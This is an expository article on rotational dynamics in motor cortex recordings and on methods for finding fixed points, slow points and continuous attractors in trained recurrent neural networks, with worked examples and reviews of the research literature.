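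A later study from the same group, *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024), separates rotation within one reach from the tendency of many reaches to rotate in the same direction. It reports that a travelling wave is sufficient for rotation within one reach. In such a wave, the correlation between two neurons depends on how far apart they are in the firing order. The principal components of the population are therefore wave-shaped patterns across the ordered neurons, and the plotted state turns as the activity passes from one pattern to the next. The rotation disappears if all the neurons peak together, or if they peak so far apart that their activity no longer overlaps. Whether reaches rotate in the same direction depends mostly on how the variation between reaches compares with the variation within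 each one.

Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that rotations and travelling waves are typically the same phenomenon. If so, a rotation alone is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because direct connections, a common input or successive stages of processing could all produce a wave. They also point out that researchers have interpreted rotations freely. Some researchers explained the absence of rotations from the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, by proposing that this area keeps track of context over time. Others gave much the same reason for the presence of rotations in a part of the temporal lobe that responds to speech.

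### What surrogate data can rule out

Churchland's group compared its recordings with simulated neurons tuned to the hand's movement, whose population activity did not rotate consistently. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning*, found that simulated velocity-tuned neurons did produce rotations when the delay between firing and movement differed from neuron to neuron. They therefore devised a test that reassigns the reaches independently for each neuron but preserves the overall relationships between neurons. The tuned neurons' rotations did not depend uniquely on which responses belonged to which reach. Michaels and colleagues conclude that a dynamical system explains the real activity better than tuning does.

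Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a more general test in 2017. It treats a recording as a block of numbers with three axes, for neurons, times and reaches. The analyst measures how activity covaries along each axis: which neurons rise together, how smoothly activity changes over time, and which reaches evoke similar responses. The analyst then generates surrogate recordings that have the same covariances but are otherwise as random as possible. If a rotation fits the surrogates as well as it fits the real data, then shared activity, smoothness and broad tuning are enough to explain the rotation.

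Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, applied this test to 553 motor cortex neurons recorded in monkeys after a sudden load pushed their arms aside. A purely rotational flow explained 41% of the variance in the state's rate of change (R² = 0.41), significantly more than in the surrogates, so the rotation is not just a by-product of those simpler features. But the test can't show what coordinated the neurons, and a significant result doesn't necessarily mean the rotation is strong. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, the rotational fit had an R² of only 0.13, which was still higher than in the surrogates.

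### Reaching and grasping

If motor cortex were a general pattern generator, it would probably show similar dynamics when the hand closes around an object. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, trained monkeys to keep their arms still while a robot brought an object towards one hand. They used 35 combinations of object shape and orientation, and analysed only the time before contact, while the monkey was shaping its hand. The main recordings came from 58 neurons in one monkey and 53 in another, with reaching data from two other monkeys for comparison.

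Rotations during grasping were weak or absent. Since the neural state might have followed a flow that was not rotational, the researchers also fitted an unrestricted linear system to the first ten principal components. It predicted changes in the state far less accurately for grasping than for reaching. They then used LFADS, a neural network that infers firing rates by assuming that a dynamical system, possibly nonlinear, generated them. LFADS raised the R² for decoding movement from 0.57 to 0.93 for reaching, but it hardly helped for grasping, where R² stayed below 0.5.

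Their last measure, called tangling, tests directly whether similar states have similar futures. For each moment t it searches for the other moment t′ that gives the largest value of

|dx/dt(t) - dx/dt(t′)|² / (|x(t) - x(t′)|² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The value is high if two nearby states move off in different directions. A pendulum's position is highly tangled on its own, but position and velocity together are not. During reaching, activity in motor cortex was much less tangled than the arm's movement. During grasping it was at least as tangled as the hand's movement, and about as tangled as activity in somatosensory cortex, which mainly responds to signals from the body.

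These results are evidence against a flow that governs all movement. They also address a worry about jPCA, since the method evidently doesn't find strong rotations in all data. But they don't rule out a lawful flow for grasping. Suresh and colleagues accept that one might exist in many more dimensions than their sample could resolve, or that stronger inputs during grasping might keep pushing the state off course.

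### Rotations without recurrent connections

Kalidindi and colleagues challenged the idea that the flow arises within motor cortex. They trained RNNs to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Unlike the networks that Sussillo and colleagues had trained to produce muscle activity, these received continuous feedback about the joints and muscles, delayed by 50 milliseconds. They trained some networks to resist a push and others to reach for a target. In both tasks, the networks' activity rotated but the muscle activity did not, as in monkeys.

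The researchers then removed the connections between units within each layer and trained the networks again. These networks could still move the arm, although their time to reach a target varied more. Their activity still rotated, with a rotational fit of 0.43 for resisting a push and 0.46 for reaching, compared with 0.55 and 0.70 for the recurrent networks. Both fits were significantly better than those of the surrogates, so a rotation can pass the surrogate test without recurrent connections.

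The rotation came from the arm. When a limb starts to move, its velocity changes before its position does, and this offset makes the pair rotate as they do in a pendulum. The activity of a network that receives both signals therefore rotates too. Kalidindi and colleagues checked this with a task in which the arm followed a target at constant speed, which disrupts the offset, and the rotational fit fell to 0.13. Sani and Shanechi (2021) note in *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations* that most experiments on motor cortex use movements that begin and end at rest, so the choice of task may have made rotations more prominent.

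The reviewers of the study doubted that the networks without recurrent connections were truly non-recurrent. With those connections set to zero, the update rule was still

h(t+1) = (1 - a) h(t) + a tanh(W s(t))

where h is the state, s the feedback, W the input weights and a about 0.5. Half of each unit's activity carried over to the next step, so every unit had a short memory of its own. In reply, Kalidindi and colleagues removed the carried-over term and ran the simulations again, and the activity was virtually identical.

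Another of the reviewers' objections can't be fixed that way. The network moves the arm, the arm changes the feedback and the feedback drives the network, so past activity still shapes future activity through a longer loop. The reviewer illustrated this with a linear system, dx/dt = Ax + u. If A is zero but u depends on x, the state still determines its own change, and the system can rotate. The simulations therefore undermine the inference from rotations to connections within motor cortex, but they aren't evidence against the idea that the state of the whole loop determines how it changes.

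Recordings from the monkeys fit this wider view. After the arm was pushed, 219 neurons in somatosensory and parietal cortex had a rotational fit of 0.49, slightly better than in motor cortex. Somatosensory activity also rotated during reaching. But feedback can't explain the activity before the arm moves, as Churchland's group had already pointed out. Kalidindi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not reproduce this early activity. It must come from processing inside the brain, possibly including inputs to motor cortex from other regions.

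Changing the feedback delay is one way to separate the two contributions. In the simulated reaches, lengthening the delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds slowed the fastest rotation from 1.90 to 1.47 cycles per second in recurrent networks, and from 1.52 to 1.12 in networks without recurrent connections. In *Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency*, Susilaradeya, Xu and colleagues (2019) varied the delay in a real tracking task. The small corrective movements changed with the delay, but the rotations in the monkey's motor cortex did not, which is evidence that the rotations do not simply reflect the feedback. The researchers still reject a purely feedforward generator, and suggest that the dynamics help the brain estimate its current situation from noisy signals while it controls the movement.

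### Can the state leave its usual path?

A recording shows the order in which neural states occur, but not whether they could have occurred in another order. Oby and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025) with a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor according to the activity of recorded neurons. The experimenters choose how activity translates into cursor movement, so they can display a sequence of neural states as a path on the screen and reward a monkey for producing it.

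The team first identified sequences of neural activity that occurred naturally in the motor cortex of rhesus monkeys, then challenged the monkeys to depart from them, for example by going through a sequence backwards. Pecchia, in Carnegie Mellon University's *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, reports that the monkeys could not do so, even though they saw what was required and would be rewarded for it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) adds that they also failed to depart sideways from a sequence, even after extended practice.

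This result is stronger evidence for a lawful flow than any rotation plot. If activity in motor cortex merely followed the movement the animal intended, the animal should have been able to reverse the path by intending a different movement. If the firing order were just a by-product of the task, a reward should have been able to change it. The result also doesn't depend on jPCA or on whether the path is circular.

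Byron Yu, one of the team's leaders, said that the sequences were obligatory over one to two hours, so "could not" applies only to that timescale. Weeks of training might change the connections and therefore the flow, and Yu said that a changed sequence would presumably mean the animal had learned a new skill. His colleague Aaron Batista called departures from the sequences "nearly impossible". Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, likewise concludes that these dynamics cannot change rapidly. The experiment also does not show where the constraint arises. The electrodes were in motor cortex, but its inputs were intact, and a loop through other brain areas could make a sequence just as hard to reverse.

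Athalye, Khanna and colleagues also used a brain-computer interface, and found that monkeys issued the same command from different population states in different movements. A tuning account in which the command alone sets the activity would predict one state per command. A flow can explain the difference, because the state must also lead to the right next command. For example, if the state rotates anticlockwise in a plane and the command is its horizontal coordinate, the states (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, -0.87) both give the command 0.5, but the command then falls from the first state and rises from the second. Athalye, Khanna and colleagues found that the same dynamics applied across movements. In their model, these dynamics reduced the input that the population needed and helped to turn feedback into commands, so a flow and feedback control can work together.

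Research in people has questioned how independent of its inputs the flow can be. Yin and Andersen (2025) explain that a strictly autonomous circuit, which has no feedback, cannot correct errors once a movement has begun. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that the dynamics depend on how long the movement lasts and pause during long movements. An autonomous flow can slow down in some part of state space, but a state that has stopped completely needs an input or noise to move again. A pause followed by further movement therefore suggests that something outside the flow helps to control its progress.

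Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, model why some changes to the translation from neural activity to cursor movement are easy to learn within a session and others are not. Earlier experiments had found that monkeys quickly adapt to a new translation if it relies on their usual patterns of activity, but struggle if it requires unfamiliar ones. Even among translations that used familiar patterns, some were much harder to learn than others. Gurnani and colleagues trained RNNs to move a cursor using feedback about its position, then changed the translation and let the networks adapt.

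Networks that could change only their input weights behaved much like monkeys. After learning, they kept about 94% of the earlier variance within their usual dimensions, compared with 90% for the monkeys. Networks that could change their recurrent weights instead kept 78%, and they learned familiar and unfamiliar patterns equally well, which monkeys do not. This suggests that over an hour or two the brain adjusts the inputs to motor cortex and leaves most of the connections within it unchanged.

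The model also links the difficulty of each translation to the flow. Inputs can easily steer the state in some directions, but must be much stronger to push it in others or against the recurrent dynamics. Measures of how easily feedback could steer the state, and of how much the feedback-driven flow had to change, predicted part of the remaining variation in learning. The cross-validated R² was 0.19 for learning speed and 0.30 for improvement in success rate, whereas measures based only on the shape of the activity predicted none of the remaining variation. These values are modest, but the model plausibly explains why Oby's monkeys failed, since running a sequence backwards would mean pushing against the flow at every step. The flow in this model includes the effects of feedback, so such a failure doesn't require an isolated pattern generator.

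The rotation is well established for reaching, and the experiments with brain-computer interfaces are strong evidence that a lawful flow constrains the activity. But neither finding shows that the flow arises within motor cortex. Susilaradeya's rotations did not change with the feedback delay, which favors a source inside the brain, but not necessarily in motor cortex. The most direct evidence about the source is a 2020 experiment by Sauerbrei and colleagues. According to Vyas and colleagues, it showed that during skilled movement the cortex needs continuous input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to generate its patterns.

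## How are the fixed points of a trained network found?

Recordings from motor cortex don't establish what produces the flow, but researchers know an artificial RNN's rule F exactly. Knowing F still doesn't explain how the network performs its task, because a network of 1,000 units can have a million recurrent connections, and F specifies how the state changes at every point of a 1,000-dimensional space. Sussillo and Barak proposed looking for the few points where the state changes little or not at all, and linearizing the dynamics there.

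### The search

Attractors are often easy to find, because a simulated network settles into them. Running the equations backwards in time leads to repellers in the same way. Neither method finds saddles, because the state escapes along a saddle's unstable directions when time runs forwards and along its stable directions when time runs backwards. Only a state exactly on the surface leading into the saddle would reach it, and a state picked at random has essentially no chance of lying there. Missing the saddles is a serious problem, since a saddle often marks the boundary between two decisions or two memories.

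Sussillo and Barak's solution is to stop following the network's own motion and minimize a different quantity:

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

This is half the squared speed of the state, which would be the kinetic energy of an object with a mass of 1. It equals zero at every fixed point and is positive everywhere else. Attractors, saddles and repellers are therefore all minima of q, and an optimizer that moves downhill on q can settle at any of them. The whole procedure has six steps:

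1. Run the trained network on typical trials and record the states it passes through.
2. Pick a random sample of these states as starting points.
3. Hold the input constant and, from each starting point, adjust x repeatedly to reduce q.
4. Keep the end points where q is below a chosen tolerance.
5. Merge end points that are so close together that they are probably the same point.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and sort the points by how many of their eigenvalues indicate growth.

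The search starts from states the network visits during trials, because a fixed point far from those states is unlikely to matter for the task. For a 1,000-unit memory network, Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states and found 26 distinct fixed points. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) describes a simple version that draws 500 states from 100 trials and takes 1,000 optimization steps from each.

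The optimizer needs the gradient of q, which is JᵀF, where J is the Jacobian of F at the current state. Sussillo and Barak also give it JᵀJ as an estimate of q's second derivatives. The exact second derivatives include extra terms multiplied by F, but these are awkward to compute and vanish at a fixed point.

The input has to stay constant during the search because the network's fixed points depend on it, as in the one-unit memory described earlier. Which value to use depends on the question. Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for networks that receive brief pulses because they wanted to know what happens between pulses. Another of their networks receives a steady input that sets the frequency of an oscillation, so they kept that input on and searched separately at each of its 51 values.

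Golub and Sussillo released software for the search in 2018, *FixedPointFinder*, which ecosyste.ms lists as a toolbox for networks built in PyTorch or TensorFlow. The procedure involves many small decisions. For example, a similar tool in the software library canns by default takes up to 5,000 optimization steps, rejects points with q above 10⁻⁸, uses a tolerance of 0.001 to decide whether two points are distinct, and discards points that lie unusually far away.

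### A saddle between two attractors

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 - x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 - x₂

At a fixed point both rates are zero, so the second equation gives x₂ = x₁/2 and the first gives either x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1. The three fixed points are therefore (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (-1, -1/2). The Jacobian has the rows (-2x₁x₂, 1 - x₁²) and (1/2, -1).

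At the origin the rows are (0, 1) and (1/2, -1), and the eigenvalues solve λ² + λ - 1/2 = 0. They are (-1 ± √3)/2, or about 0.37 and -1.37, so the origin is a saddle. States leave it along the direction (1, 0.37) and approach it along (1, -1.37). At (1, 1/2) the rows are (-1, 0) and (1/2, -1). Both eigenvalues are -1, so this point is an attractor, and by symmetry so is (-1, -1/2).

For this system,

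q = ½ [(1 - x₁²)² x₂² + (x₁/2 - x₂)²]

From the state (0.5, 0.16), minimizing q leads to a different fixed point than simulating the dynamics. The velocity there is (0.12, 0.09), so a simulation moves up and to the right and ends at the attractor (1, 1/2). The gradient of q is about (0.026, 0), so the optimizer moves left and ends at the saddle. From (0.7, 0.28), both the simulation and the optimizer end at the attractor, so a sample that contained only states like this one would miss the saddle.

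### Slow points and ghosts

A fixed point is a natural place to linearize, but Sussillo and Barak show that it isn't the only one. For a small displacement d from a state x*, the rate of change is

F(x* + d) = F(x*) + J d + ½ d F″ d + ...

where F″ stands for the second derivatives. The linear term J d dominates if it is larger than both the constant term before it and the quadratic term after it. Consider displacements of length r in one direction, with s for the speed |F(x*)|, m for the size of the linear term per unit of displacement and c for the size of the second derivative. The two conditions are mr > s and mr > ½cr², which together give

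s/m < r < 2m/c

At a fixed point s is zero, so the linear term dominates however close you get to the point. At a slow point it dominates only in a ring around the point, which exists as long as s < 2m²/c. With m = c = 1 and a speed of s = 0.01, the ring extends from a distance of 0.01 to a distance of 2. Closer in, the constant drift is larger than the linear term. The analyst can keep F(x*) in the equation as a constant input, as Sussillo and Barak do, although they found it negligible in practice.

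The search can also stop at a minimum where q is not zero. The gradient JᵀF is zero there even though F is not, usually because F points in a direction that Jᵀ maps to zero. To first order, no small displacement can then slow the state further. The gradient would also vanish if every entry of the Jacobian were zero, but this is improbable in a large network. A minimum with nonzero q is called a ghost because it can be what remains after two fixed points merge and disappear.

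Sussillo and Barak's example is

dx₁/dt = x₂ - (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ - x₂

At a fixed point, the second equation gives x₁ = x₂, and the first then becomes (x₁ - 1/2)² = -a. With a = -0.04 there are two solutions, an attractor at (0.7, 0.7) and a saddle at (0.3, 0.3). As a rises to zero, they meet at (1/2, 1/2) in a saddle-node bifurcation, and for positive a there is no fixed point.

For small positive a, q still has a minimum at (1/2, 1/2 + a/2), where the velocity is (-a/2, -a/2) and the Jacobian has rows (-1, 1) and (1, -1). The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 0, along (1, 1), and -2, along (1, -1). Sussillo and Barak give the second as -√2, but that must be a slip, since the eigenvalues have to add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, -2.

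The two eigenvalues correspond to a channel in the state space. States on either side move quickly toward it, halving their distance about every 0.35 time units. Along the channel, nothing pulls states back, and they drift slowly past the ghost. With a = 0.02, the speed at the ghost is about 0.014 and q is 10⁻⁴. If ε is the displacement of both variables along the channel, then dε/dt is roughly -(a + ε²)/2, so the complete passage takes about 2π/√a, or 44 time units. In a task that lasts 5 time units, a state near the ghost would move by only about 0.05 in each variable and would look like a stored memory, but after 100 time units that apparent memory would be gone.

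In this example, the linear term does not dominate in every direction. It is zero along the channel, where the constant drift accounts for nearly all the motion until ε² is comparable to a/2, at a distance of about 0.1. The approximation works there because the analyst has kept the constant term. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) reports that networks trained on working-memory tasks also often develop minima of speed that are not fixed points.

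### Networks that run in steps

For a network with the rule h(t+1) = F(h(t), u), a fixed point satisfies F(h, u) = h. The quantity to minimize is therefore the size of one step, which *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) writes as

q(h) = ½ |F(h, u) - h|²

In discrete time, the Jacobian is the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one. A decaying mode with eigenvalue μ has a time constant of -1/ln|μ| steps, or about 100 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.99.

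If the discrete network is a rate RNN advanced in steps of length a, an eigenvalue λ of the continuous system becomes 1 + aλ. With a = 0.1, a mode with λ = -0.1 has the eigenvalue 0.99, and its memory lasts 100 steps, which is the same 10 time units as in the continuous system. The discrete q is a² times the continuous q, because one step covers a times the velocity. A tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ on the discrete q therefore corresponds to 10⁻⁸ on the continuous q, so the same quoted tolerance may be stricter in one paper than in another.

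In discrete time, the angle of a complex eigenvalue sets the frequency of the rotation. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, used this to study networks that switch between rhythms when they receive a pulse. In one network, they searched near the average activity during each of two rhythms and found an unstable fixed point for each. At one fixed point, a pair of eigenvalues had magnitude 1.008 and turned the state by about 10 degrees per step, or 27.7 cycles per second at 1,000 steps per second. At the other, the corresponding pair had magnitude 1.011 and a frequency of 34.4 cycles per second. When they let the network run freely from the average activity of each rhythm, its output peaked at 26.6 and 32.0 cycles per second. These frequencies are close to the linear predictions, and some discrepancy is expected because a growing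 oscillation soon leaves the region where the linear approximation holds.

### Points the search misses

Because q generally has many minima, no number of starting points guarantees that the search will find them all. Researchers can add more varied starting points and check whether they lead to new fixed points, but the search can still miss a point that few starting points lead to.

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, avoid minimization altogether for one class of networks. These networks use the function max(z, 0), known as ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

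z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(z(t), 0) + h

Here A and W are matrices of weights and h is a constant. Once we assume which units are positive, the rule is linear. We can record the assumption in a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for each of the others, and solve for the fixed point exactly:

z* = (I - A - WD)⁻¹ h

The solution is a true fixed point only if its signs match the assumption. For example, a single unit with the rule z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(z(t), 0) - 1 has exactly two fixed points. Assuming that z is negative gives -2, and assuming that z is positive gives 2, so both solutions match their assumptions. If the constant is +1 instead of -1, the negative assumption gives 2 and the positive one gives -2. Both solutions contradict their assumptions, which proves that the unit has no fixed point. Minimizing q cannot prove this.

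The number of sign assumptions to check doubles with every unit, reaching about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Eisenmann and colleagues use a shortcut called SCYFI, which starts from a random assumption and solves for the fixed point. If the solution's signs don't match the assumption, SCYFI uses those signs as its next assumption and tries again. After a set number of failures, it restarts from a new random assumption. In test systems with one known fixed point, the number of assumptions it had to try usually grew no faster than a polynomial in the number of units.

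The same algebra finds cycles, in which the state returns to its starting point after several steps. One of the networks that Eisenmann and colleagues analyzed reproduces the voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. It represents the neuron's spiking as a stable cycle of 39 steps, which a search for fixed points alone would have missed. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) applies similar algebra to the surfaces along which states approach and leave a saddle.

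SCYFI almost surely succeeds if it restarts often enough, but Eisenmann and colleagues could prove strong results about its speed only under special conditions on the weights. In a large network, a search that stops after a fixed number of restarts can therefore miss fixed points, although each one it finds is exact. SCYFI also doesn't apply directly to networks that use tanh, where no region of state space is exactly linear.

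### What counts as fixed

A computer rarely brings q to exactly zero, so researchers set a tolerance for what counts as a fixed point, and their choices vary widely. Sussillo and Barak ran the optimizer with a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ for two of their networks. In a third, which keeps a running average, they accepted slow points with q up to 10⁻⁴. They also found two points in that network with q around 10⁻²¹ and called them fixed points, though they acknowledged that both might be ghosts. *JEDI* (2026) reports a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for a model of motor cortex recordings. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) instead ranks about 1,000 slow points from each memory period and computes eigenvalues at the slowest 100, so the cutoff depends on the network.

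A tolerance on q is best judged by comparing the drift it allows over a trial with the precision the task requires. In continuous time, a state with a given q moves at speed √(2q). If its speed stayed the same, a state with q = 10⁻⁴ would drift by about 0.4 over 30 time units, which could ruin a memory of a value between -1 and 1. With q = 10⁻¹⁰, it would drift by about 0.0004, which would be unnoticeable in almost any task.

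Choosing a tolerance can involve a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Sussillo and Barak wanted to replace their averaging network with a series of linear systems, each based on the slow point nearest to the current state. Strict tolerances gave more accurate linear systems, but loose ones gave slow points that covered more of the region the network used. They compromised on 2,000 points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰. They also simulated the network from many of its slow points for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial. This is a useful check because it shows where the supposedly stationary states eventually go.

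### Inputs that keep changing

Fixed points exist only for a constant input, but many tasks supply an input that changes at every step. The usual answer is to linearize in the input as well as in the state. Near a fixed point h* found with the input u*,

h(t) - h* ≈ J [h(t-1) - h*] + B [u(t) - u*]

where B is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. This treats a changing input as a series of small pushes. It fails if the input is strong enough to change the fixed points themselves.

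Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out two further difficulties. The search does not identify which fixed point applies to a given state, so analysts usually take the nearest. Small errors also build up, and when Smith and colleagues ran the linear equations forward for many steps, the predicted trajectory diverged from the real one. To get usable predictions from the standard method, they had to restart it from the network's true state at every step.

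Their remedy is to train a second system alongside the RNN. An auxiliary network takes the current state and outputs a point to expand around, and the equation above then gives the next state. Training rewards both systems for doing the task, and penalizes expansion points that are not fixed points and differences between the linear system's states and the RNN's. The result is a switching linear model, which is linear at each step but can change its expansion point between steps. When run through whole trials by itself, it had a smaller error than the standard method, even though the standard method started from the true state each time.

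Training the two systems together can change the RNN that the researcher set out to explain. On a task that requires remembering three bits, the jointly trained network had a different arrangement of fixed points from a network trained alone. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of a network that had already learned the task. On a task that requires adding up one of two inputs, however, the arrangement stayed much the same. The model also doesn't fully solve the problem of changing inputs, because the reference input u* is still zero or a constant that marks the context. It is most convincing as a way to test whether a chain of linear systems can perform the task.

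### Far from any fixed point

As Smith and colleagues explain, the Hartman-Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, provided that no mode is exactly neutral. The guarantee holds only in some neighborhood of the point. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, stress that such a neighborhood can't contain a second isolated fixed point, a limit cycle or a transition between them, though these are often what the analyst wants to understand.

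One proposal is to extend the slow directions at a fixed point into curved surfaces called spectral submanifolds. Near the fixed point, each surface lies along the eigenvectors of the slowest or fastest-growing modes. Farther away, it bends so that any state that starts on it stays on it. If the other modes decay quickly, the network's state soon approaches the surface, and an equation in one or two variables can describe how the state then changes.

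The earlier example with a saddle and two attractors is simple enough to try this by hand. The linear approximation at the saddle predicts that a state leaves along the line x₂ = 0.37x₁ and keeps moving away for ever. To find the curve that the state really follows, we can write x₂ = αx₁ + βx₁³ and require that the velocity always point along the curve. Matching powers of x₁ gives α = 0.366 and β = 0.054. Substituting this curve into the first equation leaves

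dx₁/dt = (1 - x₁²)(0.366x₁ + 0.054x₁³)

This one-variable equation has fixed points at 0, 1 and -1, so the calculation at the saddle also gives the x₁ coordinates of both attractors. It puts the upper attractor at x₂ = 0.42 instead of 0.5, and adding a fifth-order term raises this to 0.44.

Marraffa and colleagues do the equivalent for large networks by fitting the surface and the motion on it to simulated trajectories. In a 100-unit network that produces sine waves, the linear approximation at the central fixed point gives only an oscillation that grows without limit. The two-dimensional surface through that point also contains the limit cycle where the growth stops. For one input, the reduced equations predicted a frequency of 1.92 cycles per second, and the full network produced 1.91.

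The method still depends on a search for fixed points, because the surface has to start from one whose position is at least roughly known. The eigenvalues must also satisfy certain conditions, and the fitted equations are reliable only in regions that the simulated trajectories cover. Within those regions, the equations can describe events that no single linearization can.

### Continuous attractors that are almost never exact

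The search often turns up a line or ring of slow points, which analysts tend to describe as a continuous attractor. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, examine how literally to take this. They begin with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = -x₁ + max(1 - x₂, 0)

dx₂/dt = -x₂ + max(1 - x₁, 0)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and both units at or above zero is a fixed point. Between the ends of this line the eigenvalues are 0 and -2, so the network can store any value of x₁ between 0 and 1. But almost any change to the weights or constants eliminates this line of fixed points. If the constant in the first equation is 1.001 instead of 1, the only fixed point left is an attractor at (1.001, 0), and the network's state eventually drifts there from every stored value.

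But the drift along the old line is very slow. x₁ rises by 0.0005 per time unit, or only 0.015 over 30 time units. The value of q there is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so a search would find a line attractor with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ but a single attractor at one end with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. For a short task, the line attractor is the more useful description of the network.

Ságodi and colleagues show that this is a general pattern. They use a theorem that applies when the continuous attractor is bounded and the state returns to the attractor much faster than it moves along it. A small enough change to the dynamics then leaves a slow manifold, a line or ring of the same shape, close to the old one, that still attracts nearby states. States on the manifold are no longer fixed, but they move along it slowly. The average memory error after a time t is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. Conversely,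 they prove that a change to the dynamics no larger than η can turn a slow manifold with highest speed η into an exact continuous attractor.

The dynamics that remain on the manifold can vary a great deal. Randomly perturbing a six-neuron model of a fly's sense of direction broke its ring of fixed points into 2 to 12 separate ones. On a ring, attractors and saddles must alternate, unless there are no fixed points and the state circulates slowly. Marraffa and colleagues found a very simple case in a trained memory network. Other researchers had said the network had a ring attractor, but it was a loop made of one stable fixed point, one unstable fixed point and the two paths between them.

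Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks of several types and sizes to remember an angle or track a changing one. The solutions they examined all had a slow ring, but the number of fixed points on it varied widely. Networks with similar errors over the 256 steps of training could differ greatly in error over longer delays, when the state had time to reach an attractor. Rings with more fixed points generally kept the angle more accurately over long delays because the nearest attractor was closer. These results come from networks trained with noise in their states, which favors manifolds that attract nearby states, and with a linear output, which rules out some other solutions.

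For memories of this kind, the number of fixed points is therefore a poor basis for comparing networks. A network with 4 fixed points and one with 12 can hold an angle in the same way for as long as the task requires. The shape of the slow manifold and the highest speed along it are better measures. The fixed points show what happens if the delay lasts much longer.

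## What mechanisms has fixed-point analysis revealed in trained networks?

After finding a network's fixed points, the analyst has to work out what each one contributes to the task and check that the network uses it. Sussillo and Barak first did this for three networks trained on tasks they called "intentionally simple". Later researchers extended the approach to networks that process text, perform many tasks or imitate random processes.

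### Saddles that switch a memory

Sussillo and Barak trained one network to store three bits. Its three inputs are usually zero, but at random moments one of them delivers a brief pulse of +1 or -1. Each of the three outputs must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, unaffected by pulses on the other two. Engineers call a device that does this a flip-flop. The network has 1,000 randomly connected units, and training changed only the output weights. This reshaped the network's dynamics because the outputs feed back into it.

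Of the network's 26 fixed points, 8 are attractors, each storing one of the eight possible combinations of three bits. Another 16 are saddles with a single unstable direction. When Sussillo and Barak started the network slightly off a saddle along that direction, the state moved to one of the memories. Some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them, a redundancy that hand-designed memory networks lack. The last two fixed points have four unstable directions each and seem to connect three memories, but have no obvious use.

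This layout suggests that a pulse flips a bit by pushing the state past a saddle. To test this, Sussillo and Barak picked the transition from (-1, -1, -1) to (1, -1, -1) and increased the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. After a weak pulse, the state fell back to the old memory. With stronger pulses, it came closer to the saddle before falling back, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory. At least for this transition, the saddle marks the threshold between returning to the old memory and switching to the new one.

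The linearization also implies that states starting closer to the boundary should take longer to leave the saddle. Near the saddle, a displacement along the unstable direction grows as e^(λt), so a state that starts ten times closer to the boundary takes ln(10)/λ time units longer to leave, or about 2.3 time units when λ = 1.

### Oscillations around an unstable point

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves, so its activity never comes to rest. The network received a constant input, and the size of the input determined the frequency of the wave. The 51 target frequencies ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per time unit, so one cycle lasted between about 10 and 63 time units.

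For every input, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traces. The four slowest waves had a second fixed point outside the loop. At each central point, 198 modes decay and the other two form a complex pair that grows, so a state near the point spirals outwards. The imaginary part of that pair's eigenvalues gives a predicted rotation frequency, which closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

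Surprisingly, the linear approximation works even though the state circles far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along the trajectories for every frequency. A purely linear system would still spiral outwards forever. The fixed points explain how the input sets the frequency, but the amplitude depends on nonlinear terms.

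### A plane that stores two numbers

Sussillo and Barak's third network, with 100 units, receives pulses with random values between -1 and 1, spaced 5 to 30 seconds apart. After each pulse, it must output the average of the last two. If the pulses are 0.4 and -0.2, the output should be 0.1. If the next pulse is 0.8, the output should change to 0.3. The network has to store two numbers because it needs the latest value again for the next average.

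Training produced a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, which approximates the plane of attractors an engineer might build to represent two numbers, with one axis for each. At each slow point, two eigenvalues are close to zero and the other 98 modes decay quickly. The sheet has two fixed points, one attracting and one a saddle, which shape a drift along it that is too slow to matter within a trial.

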